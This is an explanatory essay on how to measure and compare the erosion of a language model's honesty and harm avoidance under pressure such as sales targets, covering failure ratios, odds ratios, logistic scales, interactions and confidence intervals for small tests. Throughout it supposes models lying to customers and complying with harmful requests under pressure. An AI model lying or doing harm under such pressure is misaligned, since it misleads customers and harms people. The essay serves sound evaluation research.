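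That threshold applies only if an agent has as many chances to do serious harm as to lie. It might instead have a chance to lie in every conversation but a chance to do serious harm in only one of every hundred. A million conversations would then produce 200,000 extra lies and 300 extra harms, and each harm would have to be about 667 times as bad as a lie to do the same total damage.

Pressure can also change how serious each failure is. For N runs, with an average damage per failure of s₀ in the neutral condition and s₁ under pressure, the expected extra damage is

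N × (p₁s₁ − p₀s₀)

Suppose the average lie costs a customer $10 in neutral runs, where the lies are mostly small exaggerations, and $20 under pressure. The expected cost per run rises from $3 to $10. Multiplying the 20-point increase in the lying rate by $10 accounts for only $2 of that $7 increase. Researchers who record only whether the model lied can't detect the higher cost per lie.

Severity weights help a developer decide where to spend money on prevention, but not which behaviour eroded faster. A developer could reverse that result by changing its opinion of how bad lies are, even if the model stayed the same.

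The percentage-point change has one main weakness, which is that it often doesn't carry over to settings with a different neutral rate. Jonathan Deeks, a medical statistician, compared the medical versions of all four measures in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002). Across 551 systematic reviews, risk ratios and odds ratios were on average more consistent from trial to trial than risk differences. VanderWeele and Knol cite similar results, including a set of 125 meta-analyses. The effect varied detectably between trials in 47% of these when measured as a difference and in 35% when measured as an odds ratio. They caution that some of this may be because variation is easier to detect on some scales than on others. Still, a tester who finds a 20-point rise in lying on one benchmark has little reason to expect the same rise on another.

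### What the failure ratio reveals about rare failures

The failure ratio is the factor by which pressure multiplies the failure rate. It is most useful for failures that developers have almost eliminated. A company that has cut its harm rate to 1% would want to know that a sales target quadruples it, which is easy to miss if the increase is reported as 3 percentage points.

The ratio can also show what share of the failures under pressure are due to the pressure. If pressure never prevents a failure, that share is 1 − p₀/p₁, which is 75% for harms and 40% for lies. A manager with a log of incidents from agents working under sales targets could use these shares to estimate how many harms and lies removing the targets would prevent.

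VanderWeele and Knol report another argument for ratios, which comes from a 1959 paper on smoking by Cornfield and colleagues. On a relative scale, smoking was strongly associated with lung cancer but not with other diseases, while on an absolute scale the associations looked similar. Some epidemiologists took an association specific to one disease as evidence of causation. This argument matters less in a controlled test of a language model, where the tester adds the pressure and already knows what differs between the two conditions.

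The failure ratio has a serious defect when the neutral rates are far apart. No failure rate can exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1/p₀. That limit is 3.33 for lying, which had a neutral rate of 30%, and 100 for harm, which had a neutral rate of 1%. The harm rate rose to 4% under pressure, a ratio of 4.0, so the ratio for lying would have been lower even if the model had lied in every run under pressure.

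A ratio can also be large when the absolute change is small. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* warns readers about studies that publish only relative measures, which can suggest a meaningful benefit when the absolute difference is modest. A rise in harm from 0.01% to 0.04% has the same failure ratio as a rise from 1% to 4%, but adds 300 harms per million runs instead of 30,000.

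### The argument for counting the runs that stay safe

Sheps had a rule for choosing between the two ratios. For a beneficial treatment such as a vaccine, she would count the people who fall ill, because the vaccine could have helped them. For a harmful influence such as smoking, she would count the survivors, because only someone who would otherwise have lived can die from it. Pressure is a harmful influence because it can make a model lie in a run where it would have been honest, but it cannot add a lie to a run where the model would have lied anyway.

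On Sheps's reasoning, the natural measure of erosion is the share of otherwise safe runs that pressure spoils:

1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

This is the loss of safe behaviour in the opening table, which was 3.0% for harm and 28.6% for lying. The same idea has appeared in several fields. Huitfeldt traces it to a 1925 paper by the entomologist W. S. Abbott, who wanted to measure how many insects a spray killed among those that would otherwise have survived.

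Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette to show when the retention ratio works best. One chamber in six holds a bullet, and each player also has some chance of dying from another cause. Playing raises the risk of death by 16.5 points for someone whose background risk is 1%, and by 11.7 points for someone whose background risk is 30%. The failure ratios are 17.5 and 1.4. But each player who would otherwise have survived has a five-in-six chance of surviving the game, so the retention ratio is 5/6 for both. If pressure on a model likewise has the same chance of spoiling any run that would have gone well, the retention ratio is the right measure, and honesty eroded much more in the invented example.

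Whether pressure acts like that is an empirical question. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), named after Sheps's paper, uses causal models to find when her preferred ratio stays stable between groups of patients. One condition, in Huitfeldt's account, is that susceptibility to the treatment is independent of background risk. In the LessWrong discussion *shall we count the living or the dead*, a reader objected that the two are probably correlated, because the same internal factors may produce a side effect with or without the drug. The objection seems at least as strong for language models. A model that exaggerates a product's benefits in 30% of neutral runs may have learned a habit that a sales target makes worse. Pressure would then cause exaggeration in a larger share of its remaining runs than it would for a model that rarely exaggerates.

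Huitfeldt also offers an evolutionary reason why Sheps's pattern might be common in medicine. Human ancestors had no modern drugs, so traits that matter only when someone takes a drug had no effect on survival and could persist. But developers now train some language models in environments designed to provoke deception, so training can act on traits that matter only under pressure. The biological argument therefore gives little reason to expect a stable retention ratio in these models.

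Reading the loss as a share of spoiled runs also requires that pressure never prevents a failure. In Xu and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 5, deception fell and refusals rose as they added inducements, which suggests that pressure sometimes does prevent one. Suppose pressure turns 25 of 70 honest runs into lies and 5 of the 30 lies into refusals. The lying rate still rises from 30% to 50%, and the formula still gives 28.6%, although pressure spoiled 35.7% of the honest runs.

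Even if pressure never prevents a failure, the result of applying Sheps's rule depends on whether the analyst treats adding or removing the sales target as the intervention. If the intervention is adding the target, which is harmful, the analyst counts the runs that would otherwise have been safe, and by that measure honesty eroded more than harm avoidance. If it is removing the target, which is beneficial, the analyst counts the failures, and removal prevents 75% of the harms but only 40% of the lies. Deeks's results fit the rule for beneficial treatments. In 114 meta-analyses of interventions meant to prevent a bad event, the absolute benefit was greatest where that event was most common, as a constant ratio of bad events would predict. These results give Sheps some support but do not test her rule for harmful influences.

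### Why the odds ratio avoids the reversal and causes other confusion

Counting successes instead of failures turns each odds ratio into its reciprocal. The ratio for harm goes from 4.1 to 0.24 and the ratio for lying from 2.3 to 0.43. Harm is still further from 1, the value that means no change, so the ranking is the same whichever outcome is counted. The odds ratio also has no upper limit at any neutral rate between 0% and 100%, and applying it to a new neutral rate never predicts a failure rate above 100%.

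Its main practical problem is that people misread it. Davies, Crombie and Tavakoli (1998) observe in *When can odds ratios mislead?* that odds ratios are hard to understand directly and that readers usually take them for ratios of risks. The two ratios are close when failures are rare, as with harm in the invented example, where the odds ratio is 4.1 and the failure ratio is 4.0, but they differ more when failures are common. A reader who takes the odds ratio of 2.3 to mean that lying became 2.3 times as likely would expect a lying rate of 70% under pressure, but the actual rate was 50%.

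*Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives an example from a study of subsidies for malaria tests. People who received a subsidy were 1.45 times as likely to get tested, but the odds ratio was 2.7. It is less clear how often this difference causes trouble. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) examined 193 trials from five leading medical journals that had a yes-or-no primary outcome. Of these, 24 gave an odds ratio for that outcome, and in five of those the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%. The simplest remedy is to report both. Altman and colleagues (1998) recommended this in *Odds ratios should be avoided when events are common* whenever the two differ markedly. The *BMJ* first misprinted their advice as "surely it makes no sense" and later corrected it.

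Odds ratios are especially easy to misread when two are compared. Suppose pressure doubles both failure rates, from 1% to 2% for harm and from 30% to 60% for lying. The odds ratios are 2.02 and 3.5, so honesty seems to have eroded more even though the failure ratios are identical. *Distributional interaction* warns that odds ratios can make such a difference appear even when the outcome is rare. The odds ratio for a mixture of tasks can also fall outside the range of the odds ratios for its parts, which complicates pooling.

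The best argument for the odds ratio is that it might stay constant across different neutral rates, which would allow a direct comparison of harm and lying despite their different starting points. The medical evidence is mixed. Deeks found odds ratios more consistent than differences in risk, but on average no more consistent than ratios of risks. VanderWeele and Knol suspect that researchers often use odds ratios because logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them automatically.

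Scanlan shows how much the odds ratio can change when the underlying gap stays fixed. He imagines four employers, each hiring from two groups. The difference in average qualifications between the groups is the same for every employer, but each employer sets a different cutoff, so the advantaged group's hiring rate ranges from 20% to 80%. The four measures rank the employers in four different orders, and Scanlan concludes that none of them reliably measures bias. He would instead estimate the difference between the hidden distributions, which amounts to measuring the latent disposition.

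The rankings make the odds ratio look worse than it is, though. Across the four employers it varies only between 2.24 and 2.53, while the ratio of hiring rates varies between 1.26 and 2.22. Treating the odds ratio as constant seems a reasonable approximation for rates between 20% and 80%, but it may still change a good deal near zero, where a harm rate of 1% lies.

Testers can check the assumption on language models. They could apply the same pressure to another set of lying tasks, on which the model lies in 10% of neutral runs. If the odds ratio of 2.3 carries over, the lying rate under pressure should be about 21%. It should be 17% if the failure ratio carries over instead, 30% if the percentage-point change does, and 36% if the retention ratio does. With enough runs, testers could distinguish most of these results. Even if one measure predicted the lying rate well, that would not prove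 that it works for comparing lying with harm.

### Why equal erosion on one scale is unequal on another

To claim that honesty eroded faster, we need to know what lying rate would count as equal erosion. If harm rises from 1% to 4% and lying starts at 30%, each measure gives a different rate.

| Measure | Lying rate under pressure that would count as equal erosion |
|---|---|
| Retention ratio | 32.1% |
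| Percentage-point change | 33% |
| Odds ratio | 63.9% |
| Failure ratio | 120% |

The actual rate of 50% is well above the first two values and well below the others. Lying could never have matched harm on the failure ratio, because that would have required a rate of 120%, and a rate can't exceed 100%.

Such disagreement is almost unavoidable. Suppose harm starts at rate a, lying starts at rate b, and pressure raises both by the same amount d. Their failure ratios are 1 + d/a and 1 + d/b, so both scales show equal erosion only if pressure has no effect (d = 0) or the two behaviours start from the same rate (a = b).

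VanderWeele and Knol state that whenever two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Here the factors are the pressure and the kind of behaviour, so finding an interaction on some scale shows little more than that both factors matter.

In *The Problem with Interactions*, Grossmann (2025) makes the same point with a table of success rates. The rate is 60% with neither of two factors present, 30% with one and 80% with the other. If the factors do not interact, the rate with both present should be 50% on the percentage-point scale, 40% on the ratio scale and 53.3% on the odds scale. Grossmann calculates the 40% from ratios of successes, and using ratios of failures would give 65%. He notes that with a large enough sample, no effect in one model becomes a true effect in another. More data would make each of these answers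 more precise but would not bring them closer together.

Some conclusions are the same whichever measure is used. If pressure made a model lie more and do less harm, perhaps because it recognised the pressure and refused, all four measures would show that pressure had weakened honesty but not harm avoidance. VanderWeele and Knol describe a similar medical case, in which breast-cancer treatment with tamoxifen gave worse results than treatment without it for younger patients with low levels of a certain hormone receptor, and better results for everyone else. All four measures also rank the two behaviours the same way when their neutral rates are equal, because the ranking then depends only on which failure rate is higher under pressure.

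### Choosing a measure before seeing the results

The choice of measure should depend on the decision it will inform. A company that wants to know how many reviewers to hire needs the change in percentage points, the number of runs, and the severity of each failure. An incident investigator who wants to know how many failures to blame on a sales target can use the failure ratio. A tester who wants to know how often pressure causes failures in runs that would otherwise have gone well should start with the retention ratio, if pressure rarely prevents failures. Someone predicting failure rates in a new setting should use whichever measure has varied least across earlier tests with different neutral rates.

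Researchers who compare honesty with harm avoidance often want to know which disposition is weaker. None of the four measures can show this without an assumption about how dispositions turn into failure rates. The odds ratio treats failures and successes alike, which is mathematically convenient but provides no evidence that the odds scale is the right one for describing how a model's honesty and harm avoidance respond to pressure.

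Researchers should also name their main measure before they collect data. In the invented example, a researcher could argue that honesty is fragile by reporting the change in percentage points, or that refusal training is fragile by reporting the failure ratio, without misstating a number. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions on both the additive and the ratio scale, which makes selective reporting harder. Even epidemiologists have been slow to do this. In a sample of 75 studies from five leading journals, 61% assessed an interaction or a difference in effects between groups, but only one study reported it on the additive scale.

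*Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) says that papers often give too little information for readers to judge an interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales, and it provides template tables for reporting it. A test of lying and harm needs to report the four failure rates and the number of runs behind each. If a paper reports only that harm rose fourfold and lying by two-thirds, readers can't work out the extra incidents, the retention ratios or the odds ratios.

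## How a bounded scale creates or hides a difference

Because a failure rate must stay between 0% and 100% while the disposition behind it is unbounded, a large change in disposition may barely move the rate near either end. To work out whether pressure weakened honesty more than harm avoidance, a researcher therefore has to assume something about how disposition translates into failure rate, and reasonable assumptions can give opposite answers.

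### What the ceiling conceals

A model with a 99% refusal rate has almost no room to improve, but pressure lowers that rate, which can fall by up to 99 points. The ceiling is a problem because a near-perfect score doesn't show how much stronger the model's harm avoidance is than the test requires.

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, note that ceiling effects may be particularly severe in dementia screening, because the tests are meant to detect borderline and impaired performance. A healthy person could get full marks, lose some of their memory, and get full marks again. A test made up of openly harmful requests is similarly insensitive to changes in a model heavily trained to refuse them.

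The exam-question formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from shows how much such a test can miss. A model whose trait exceeds what the tasks require by a margin of 9.2 fails 0.01% of the time. If pressure removes half of that margin, the failure rate rises by about 1 percentage point, to 1%. Removing the other half raises it by 49 points, to 50%. A tester who stopped after the first loss would report that the model still refused 99% of requests, even though half of its margin was gone.

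### Equal pushes and unequal rises

The same idea in terms of failures is

p = F(d + s)

Here d is the model's disposition to fail on a set of tasks, s is the push that pressure adds (zero in the neutral condition), and F is a rising curve that turns d + s into a failure rate between 0 and 1. A common choice for F is the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Its inverse is the logit, ln[p/(1 − p)], so a push of one unit adds one logit, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.72.

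The slope of the curve determines how far a small push moves the rate. For the logistic curve, it is

dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = [1 / (1 + e^(−x))] × [e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))] = p(1 − p)

At a failure rate of 1% the slope is about 0.01, and at 30% it is 0.21. The same small push therefore adds about 21 times as many percentage points to a lying rate of 30% as to a harm rate of 1%.

| Push from pressure | Harm rate | Lying rate |
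|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 30% |
| 1 logit | 2.7% | 53.8% |
| 2 logits | 6.9% | 76.0% |
| 3 logits | 16.9% | 89.6% |
| 4 logits | 35.5% | 95.9% |

Suppose pressure shifts both behaviours by one logit. Harm rises by 1.7 percentage points and lying by 23.8, so lying seems to respond about 14 times as much, although the shift was the same. The curve can also hide a real difference. If pressure shifts harm by two logits and lying by only one, the harm rate still reaches just 6.9%, and its rise is about a quarter of the rise in lying.

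Under heavier pressure the distortion reverses. Raising the pressure from three logits to four adds about 19 points to the harm rate and only 6 to the lying rate, because the lying rate is now near the top of its scale. A tester who compared no pressure with light pressure and another who compared heavy with very heavy pressure could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, even though its two dispositions always moved together.

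### False interactions in statistical models

Researchers usually test whether pressure affects two behaviours differently by fitting a regression with an interaction term. The simplest version, a linear model, assumes that each factor adds a fixed number of percentage points. If the effects instead add on the logit scale, the linear model can show an interaction between factors that act independently.

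Domingue and colleagues measured how often this happens. They generated yes-or-no outcomes from a logistic curve in which the effects of two factors added up, so there was no true interaction. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 250 to 1,000 observations. When about 88% of the outcomes were "yes", the linear model found false interactions well above the intended rate of 5%. Larger samples raised the rate further, because the error came from the shape of the model.

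They also show algebraically where the false interaction comes from. If x and z are the two factors, the logistic curve F(b₀ + b₁x + b₂z) can be expanded as a series of powers, and one of the terms is

−(1/8) b₀b₁b₂xz

A linear model treats any effect of the product xz as an interaction. This term is zero when b₀ is zero, which corresponds to a typical failure rate of 50%, and b₀ is negative when the rate is lower. If x is the change from harm tasks to lying tasks, z is the pressure, and both raise the failure rate, the term is positive. In the linear model, pressure would then appear to weaken honesty more than harm avoidance, even if it affects both dispositions equally.

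Domingue and colleagues cite a 2020 study of major depression that tested whether genetic risk mattered more for people who had experienced trauma. The study found a significant interaction with a linear model but not with a logistic one. More generally, *Interacting With Curves* reports that assuming straight lines in realistic situations can produce a false-positive rate of 100% and an estimated effect that reliably has the wrong sign.

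In the simulations, switching to a logistic model brought the false positive rate back to 5%. This is a good reason not to use a linear model for rates near zero, but it doesn't show that the logistic model is right for honesty and harm avoidance. Domingue and colleagues generated the data with a logistic curve, so the logistic model was correct by construction, but nobody can be sure that a language model's lying and harm rates follow that curve.

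### Why the odds ratio is not a neutral referee

Comparing odds ratios means comparing shifts in logits, so it measures erosion of the disposition correctly only if the curve is logistic. The main alternative is the probit model, which uses the cumulative normal distribution. Both models can be pictured as adding random variation to each run, with a failure whenever the total crosses a threshold. The probit model assumes that this variation is normally distributed, while the logistic model assumes a similar shape with heavier tails, so extreme values are more common.

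The table below converts the invented example to both scales and adds a case in which the harm rate rises to only 3%. The two scales have different units, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Assumed curve | Harm, 1% to 4% | Harm, 1% to 3% | Lying, 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (shift in logits) | 1.42 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Normal (shift in probits) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

In the original example, pressure moved harm avoidance 67% further than honesty on the logistic curve, but only 10% further on the normal curve. If the harm rate had reached 3% instead of 4%, harm avoidance would still have moved further on the logistic curve, but honesty would have moved further on the normal curve.

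The disagreement comes from the tail, where refusal training puts the harm rate. The two curves have nearly the same shape in the middle of the scale, but at a rate of 1% they differ in how large a push it takes to produce a few more failures.

It is hard to tell from the rates which curve is right. If pressure pushed both dispositions equally and lying rose from 30% to 50%, harm should rise from 1% to 2.3% on the logistic curve and to 3.6% on the normal one. With enough runs, a tester could distinguish these two results, but they would identify the right curve only if the tester already knew that the pushes were equal, which is what is in dispute.

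### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes this problem in psychology. In its example, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and their recall falls further in the second. We can't tell from these recall rates in which condition people forgot faster, because that depends on how the quality of the information in memory relates to the chance of recalling it. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relation, all of which fit the recall rates. On two of them, quality also fell further in the second condition. On the third it fell equally in both, and on the fourth it fell further in the first.

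An interaction is removable if it disappears under some rescaling that always gives higher rates higher values, as logits and probits do. According to Loftus, only crossover interactions survive every such rescaling. In a crossover, the order of one factor's levels depends on the level of the other factor. The invented example has no crossover, because lying is more common than harm in both conditions and pressure raises both rates.

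The problem can arise even when measurement is accurate. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, imagine occasional runners who get a free place in a race either one week or three months beforehand, and who run it alone or with a friend. Having a friend adds one training session a week in both groups. Runners who get their place one week beforehand go from two sessions to three, and their race time falls from 30 minutes to 25. Those who get it three months beforehand go from four sessions to five, and their time falls from 23 minutes to 22. A stopwatch measures race times very well, but the friend seems to matter five times as much to the first group because each extra session helps less than the one before. Pressure on a language model could likewise have equal effects at an early stage of its processing and unequal effects on its answers.

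Many psychologists seem unaware of Loftus's argument. For *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2011), Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors. In one version, the fictional Dr. Doyle finds that recall drops more over time in young adults than in older ones, and concludes that the delay affects young adults' long-term memory more. Only four participants correctly identified the removable interaction. None of the 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned the issue. They also found 66 significant interactions between pairs of two-level factors in one year of *Psychology and Aging*, and classified only four as nonremovable.

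Sampling error can make observed averages form a crossover when the true averages do not, or hide a crossover that exists, as Loftus mentions in a note. For decades researchers had no statistical procedure for deciding whether an interaction was removable. The monotonic linear model test, a recent attempt to provide one, checks whether the data are consistent with effects that add up on a hidden scale, assuming only that the observed rates rise with that scale. True rates of 1%, 4%, 30% and 50% are consistent with such effects, so extra runs would not reveal which behaviour eroded more.

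Larger experiments allow a further check, called double cancellation. Suppose a tester measures three behaviours, A, B and C, under low, medium and high pressure. A fails more often under medium pressure (70%) than B does under high pressure (65%), and B fails more often under low pressure (45%) than C does under medium pressure (35%). If the effects of behaviour and pressure add up on some scale, adding these two inequalities shows that A under low pressure must fail at least as often as C under high pressure. In an example from Loftus with these numbers, A fails 50% of the time under low pressure and C fails 55% of the time under high pressure, so no rescaling can make the effects additive, even though there is no crossover. This check needs a third behaviour, and it can show that the behaviours respond differently but not which eroded most.

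### When one change is larger on every scale

Suppose pressure raises the harm rate from a to a′ and the lying rate from b to b′. Under an order-preserving rescaling g, harm changes by g(a′) − g(a) and lying by g(b′) − g(b). Harm has the larger change under every such rescaling only if the interval from a to a′ contains the interval from b to b′.

To see that containment is enough, assume that a ≤ b and b′ ≤ a′. The difference between the two changes is

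[g(a′) − g(a)] − [g(b′) − g(b)] = [g(a′) − g(b′)] + [g(b) − g(a)]

Because g preserves order, neither bracket on the right can be negative. Harm therefore changes at least as much as lying, and more unless the two intervals are identical.

Containment is also necessary. If it fails, part of the lying interval lies outside the harm interval. A rescaling can stretch that part by any amount without changing the harm interval, so lying has the larger change on some scale. The same proof works with lying and harm swapped.

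In the invented example, harm rises from 1% to 4% and lying from 30% to 50%. Neither interval contains the other, so rescaling the rates can make either behaviour look as if it eroded more. Replacing the four rates with their ranks makes the changes equal, since harm goes from 1 to 2 and lying from 3 to 4. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest defining an interaction as uninterpretable if ranking the data removes it.

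If lying starts at a higher rate than harm, the lying interval can't contain the harm interval. The rule then implies that no result can show honesty eroded faster on every scale, as long as pressure raises both rates. This holds even if lying rises from 30% to 99% while harm rises from 1% to 4%.

The opposite claim, that harm rose more than lying, can hold on every order-preserving scale, but only if the harm rate reaches or passes the lying rate. A rise in harm from 1% to 55% is larger than a rise in lying from 30% to 50% on any such scale. A rise in harm from 1% to 45% is not, because a rescaling could stretch the region between 45% and 50% until the rise in lying is larger. Because refusal training lowers the neutral harm rate, an assumption about the curve is needed to conclude that lying rose more, but this is not evidence that harm rose more.

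Garcia-Marques and colleagues reach the same condition by another route. An experiment with two behaviours and two levels of pressure has three effects, and they show that the smallest can always be an artefact of the scale. In the invented example, these effects are

- the difference between the behaviours, (30 + 50) − (1 + 4) = 75
- the effect of pressure, (50 + 4) − (30 + 1) = 23
- the interaction, (50 − 30) − (4 − 1) = 17

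The interaction is the smallest of the three effects. It equals the change in lying minus the change in harm, while the effect of pressure is the sum of the two changes. When pressure increases lying more than harm, the interaction can exceed the effect of pressure only if harm falls, and it can exceed the difference between the behaviours only if lying starts below harm.

The one remaining exception is a harm rate that pressure leaves exactly unchanged, since a change of zero is smaller than any rise in lying on any scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline because they depend on showing that an effect is exactly zero. The researchers also warn against relying on a condition that is too easy or too hard. A push of 0.2 logits adds only about 2 harmful runs per thousand when the neutral harm rate is near 1%, but 44 lies per thousand when the neutral lying rate is 30%. An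 apparently unchanged harm rate is therefore weak evidence that pressure had no effect on harm avoidance.

Two results of exactly 0% are even less informative. Loftus assumes that no true rate is 0 or 1, and a model that never fails in a test may still have a small chance of failing. Its harm avoidance could have weakened a lot between conditions without producing a failure in either.

### Whether lying and harm share a scale

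The containment rule assumes that the same rescaling applies to both behaviours. This is reasonable for the rates themselves, since each is a share of runs. Wagenmakers and colleagues have no objection to interpreting an interaction in the observed data, but they object when researchers assume that it also holds for the hidden process.

A shared scale is much harder to defend when comparing dispositions, because the lying test and the harm test could each have their own curve relating disposition to measured rate. Then, even if the range of one change contained the range of the other, that wouldn't prove which disposition changed more. For example, if harm rose from 1% to 55% and lying from 30% to 50%, an analyst could still choose a curve for harm that made its change the smaller one.

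This matters even if both curves are logistic but differ in steepness, the quantity a in the exam-question formula. If the harm tasks are twice as steep as the lying tasks, the shift of 1.42 logits in harm comes from a push of only 0.71, compared with 0.85 for lying. Honesty has eroded more, although harm has the larger odds ratio. Harm tests could well be steeper if they consist of similar overt requests, because a model that starts to comply with one would probably start to comply with the others at about the same point.

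The equal pushes in the earlier table also depend on this assumption. They show that equal changes in disposition could produce very different rises in the two rates, but no experiment has established what would count as an equal change in honesty and in harm avoidance. A shared scale is easiest to accept when both behaviours are responses to the same kind of choice under the same pressure. It is harder to accept for a sales conversation and a request for weapon instructions, which have much less in common.

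### What a theory of the curve can add

The containment rule is very strict because it allows for rescalings that nobody would seriously propose. For example, a change in harm from 1% to 45% fails the rule when compared with a change in lying from 30% to 50%. But the change in harm would be the smaller one only on a scale where the gap between 45% and 50% is larger than the gap between 1% and 30%. Most researchers would reject that scale, and a theory of the curve can justify ruling it out.

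Loftus allows that a researcher who knows the exact curve can convert the rates to the hidden scale and compare the changes there. Some interactions without a crossover also become interpretable if the researcher knows only that the curve always flattens as it rises, or always steepens. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped does not help, because an S-shaped curve steepens in one part and flattens in another.

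Logistic and normal curves both get steeper as the failure rate rises towards 50%. Suppose a researcher assumes only that lying and harm share a curve with this property. Harm starts at a lower rate, where the curve is flatter, so each percentage point it gains takes a larger push. If harm rises by at least as many points as lying, harm avoidance must have eroded more. A rise in harm from 1% to 25%, alongside a rise in lying from 30% to 50%, would meet this condition, even though the harm rate stays below the lying rate.

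The same assumption doesn't support the claim that honesty eroded faster. A steepening curve would produce a larger rise in lying even if honesty had eroded no faster, and the assumption doesn't specify how much the curve steepens. Supporting the claim requires a specific curve. If harm rises from 1% to 4%, lying has to rise from 30% to more than 63.9% on the logistic curve, but only to more than about 52% on the normal one. If lying rose to 70%, honesty would have eroded more under either curve. That would be a useful result, though someone who believed in a curve with heavier tails could still reject it.

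One argument for the logistic curve applies to language models and has no parallel in research on people. When a model chooses between two one-word answers, it computes a score for each, and at the standard sampling setting the log odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference between the scores. The logit scale therefore describes how the model makes this kind of choice. Most pressure tests are more complicated because the model may reason at length before it acts, so the result depends on a long series of such choices. The average over different prompts can also depart from a logistic curve, even if each prompt follows one exactly.

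Even a correct account of the mechanism can settle whether two factors interact at only one level. Wagenmakers and colleagues discuss a model of reaction times in which people gather evidence at a certain rate until they have enough to respond. Two factors might have additive effects on that rate and still interact in the neural activity that produces it. A language model's scores likewise come from many layers of nonlinear calculation. A researcher could therefore show that pressure moved the scores for lying further than the scores for harm, and someone else could find the opposite in an earlier layer. Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single proper scale exists and advise researchers to state which model their conclusion depends on.

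## Few failures, grading mistakes and mixed prompts

The calculations so far treated the four failure rates as exact. In practice, a tester estimates them from a limited number of runs, an imperfect grader decides which runs failed, and each rate averages over prompts that may differ greatly. Small counts and runs wrongly graded as failures cause the most error in a harm rate near zero, while mixing prompts mainly distorts the odds ratio of a lying test.

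### Comparing 0 harmful runs with 4

Suppose a tester runs a harm test 200 times in each condition and sees 0 harmful runs without pressure and 4 with it. The harm rate rose by 2 percentage points, but the failure ratio and the odds ratio both require dividing by zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (the failures and the safe runs in each condition), which gives an odds ratio of

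(4.5 / 196.5) / (0.5 / 200.5) = 9.2

The choice of 0.5 is a convention, and it matters here. Adding 1 instead gives 5.1, and adding 0.1 gives 42.

The uncertainty is also very large. If the four counts are a, b, c and d, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the odds ratio is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

so the smallest count dominates. In this example the adjusted zero contributes 2 of the 2.23 under the square root. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 170, so the data are compatible with pressure halving the odds of harm or multiplying them by 170.

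A lying test of the same size, with 60 lies in 200 neutral runs and 100 in 200 runs under pressure, has an odds ratio of 2.3 and an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. That interval lies inside the one for harm, so the experiment can't show which odds ratio is larger. It does show that lying rose by more percentage points. The hybrid score interval, which is designed for differences between two rates, runs from −0.2 to 5.0 points for harm and from 10 to 29 points for lying. A small study can therefore easily find a clear difference on the measure that favours "honesty eroded more" and no clear difference on the measures that might favour the opposite.

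The odds ratio remains imprecise when there are only a few neutral failures. With 2 and 8 harmful runs out of 200 per condition, matching the 1% and 4% in the invented example, its confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 20. The tester would need about 1,600 runs in each of the four conditions for the difference between odds ratios of 4.1 and 2.3 to just reach conventional statistical significance.

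### What a zero rules out

If a model's true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful run in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 runs without harm, a tester can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 1.5%, so a rate of 1%, as in the invented example, is still possible. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without harm.

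Rounding can hide failures even in a large test. Some system cards give harm rates as fractions to two decimal places, so any rate below 0.5% appears as 0.00. In a test of 4,000 requests, a score of 0.00 could include as many as 19 harmful answers. The harm rate could also quadruple under pressure, from 0.1% to 0.4%, and still appear as 0.00.

The same rounding hardly affects a lying rate. A printed 0.43 covers rates from 42.5% to 43.5%, and the odds at the two ends differ by about 4%. For a printed 0.01, which covers rates from 0.5% to 1.5%, the odds differ threefold.

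### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval for a failure rate p̂ measured in n runs is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval has zero width when a test has no failures, as if the tester were certain that the true rate was zero. It can also extend below zero. Under their condition, this happens when a test of 14 or more runs has one, two or three failures.

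Both problems appear in published harm rates. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models for harmful compliance and for refusal of harmless prompts. On one benchmark, they report harmful compliance of 0.00% ± 0.00 for several models and 0.30% ± 0.42 for Llama-3-8B. The interval widths imply about 650 harmful prompts per model, so the 0.30% comes from two harmful answers. By the rule of three, the models with no harmful answers could have true rates up to about 0.5%.

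Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100% and measured how often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate. With 100 runs, it did so 92.5% of the time on average, but much less often when the true rate was near zero. For example, a model with a true harm rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 100 runs, and the interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

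They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and has a sensible width even when no failures are observed. For Llama-3-8B, the interval is about 0.1% to 1.1%. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about the rate (the prior) and update it with the data. Their prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary safe run to the data.

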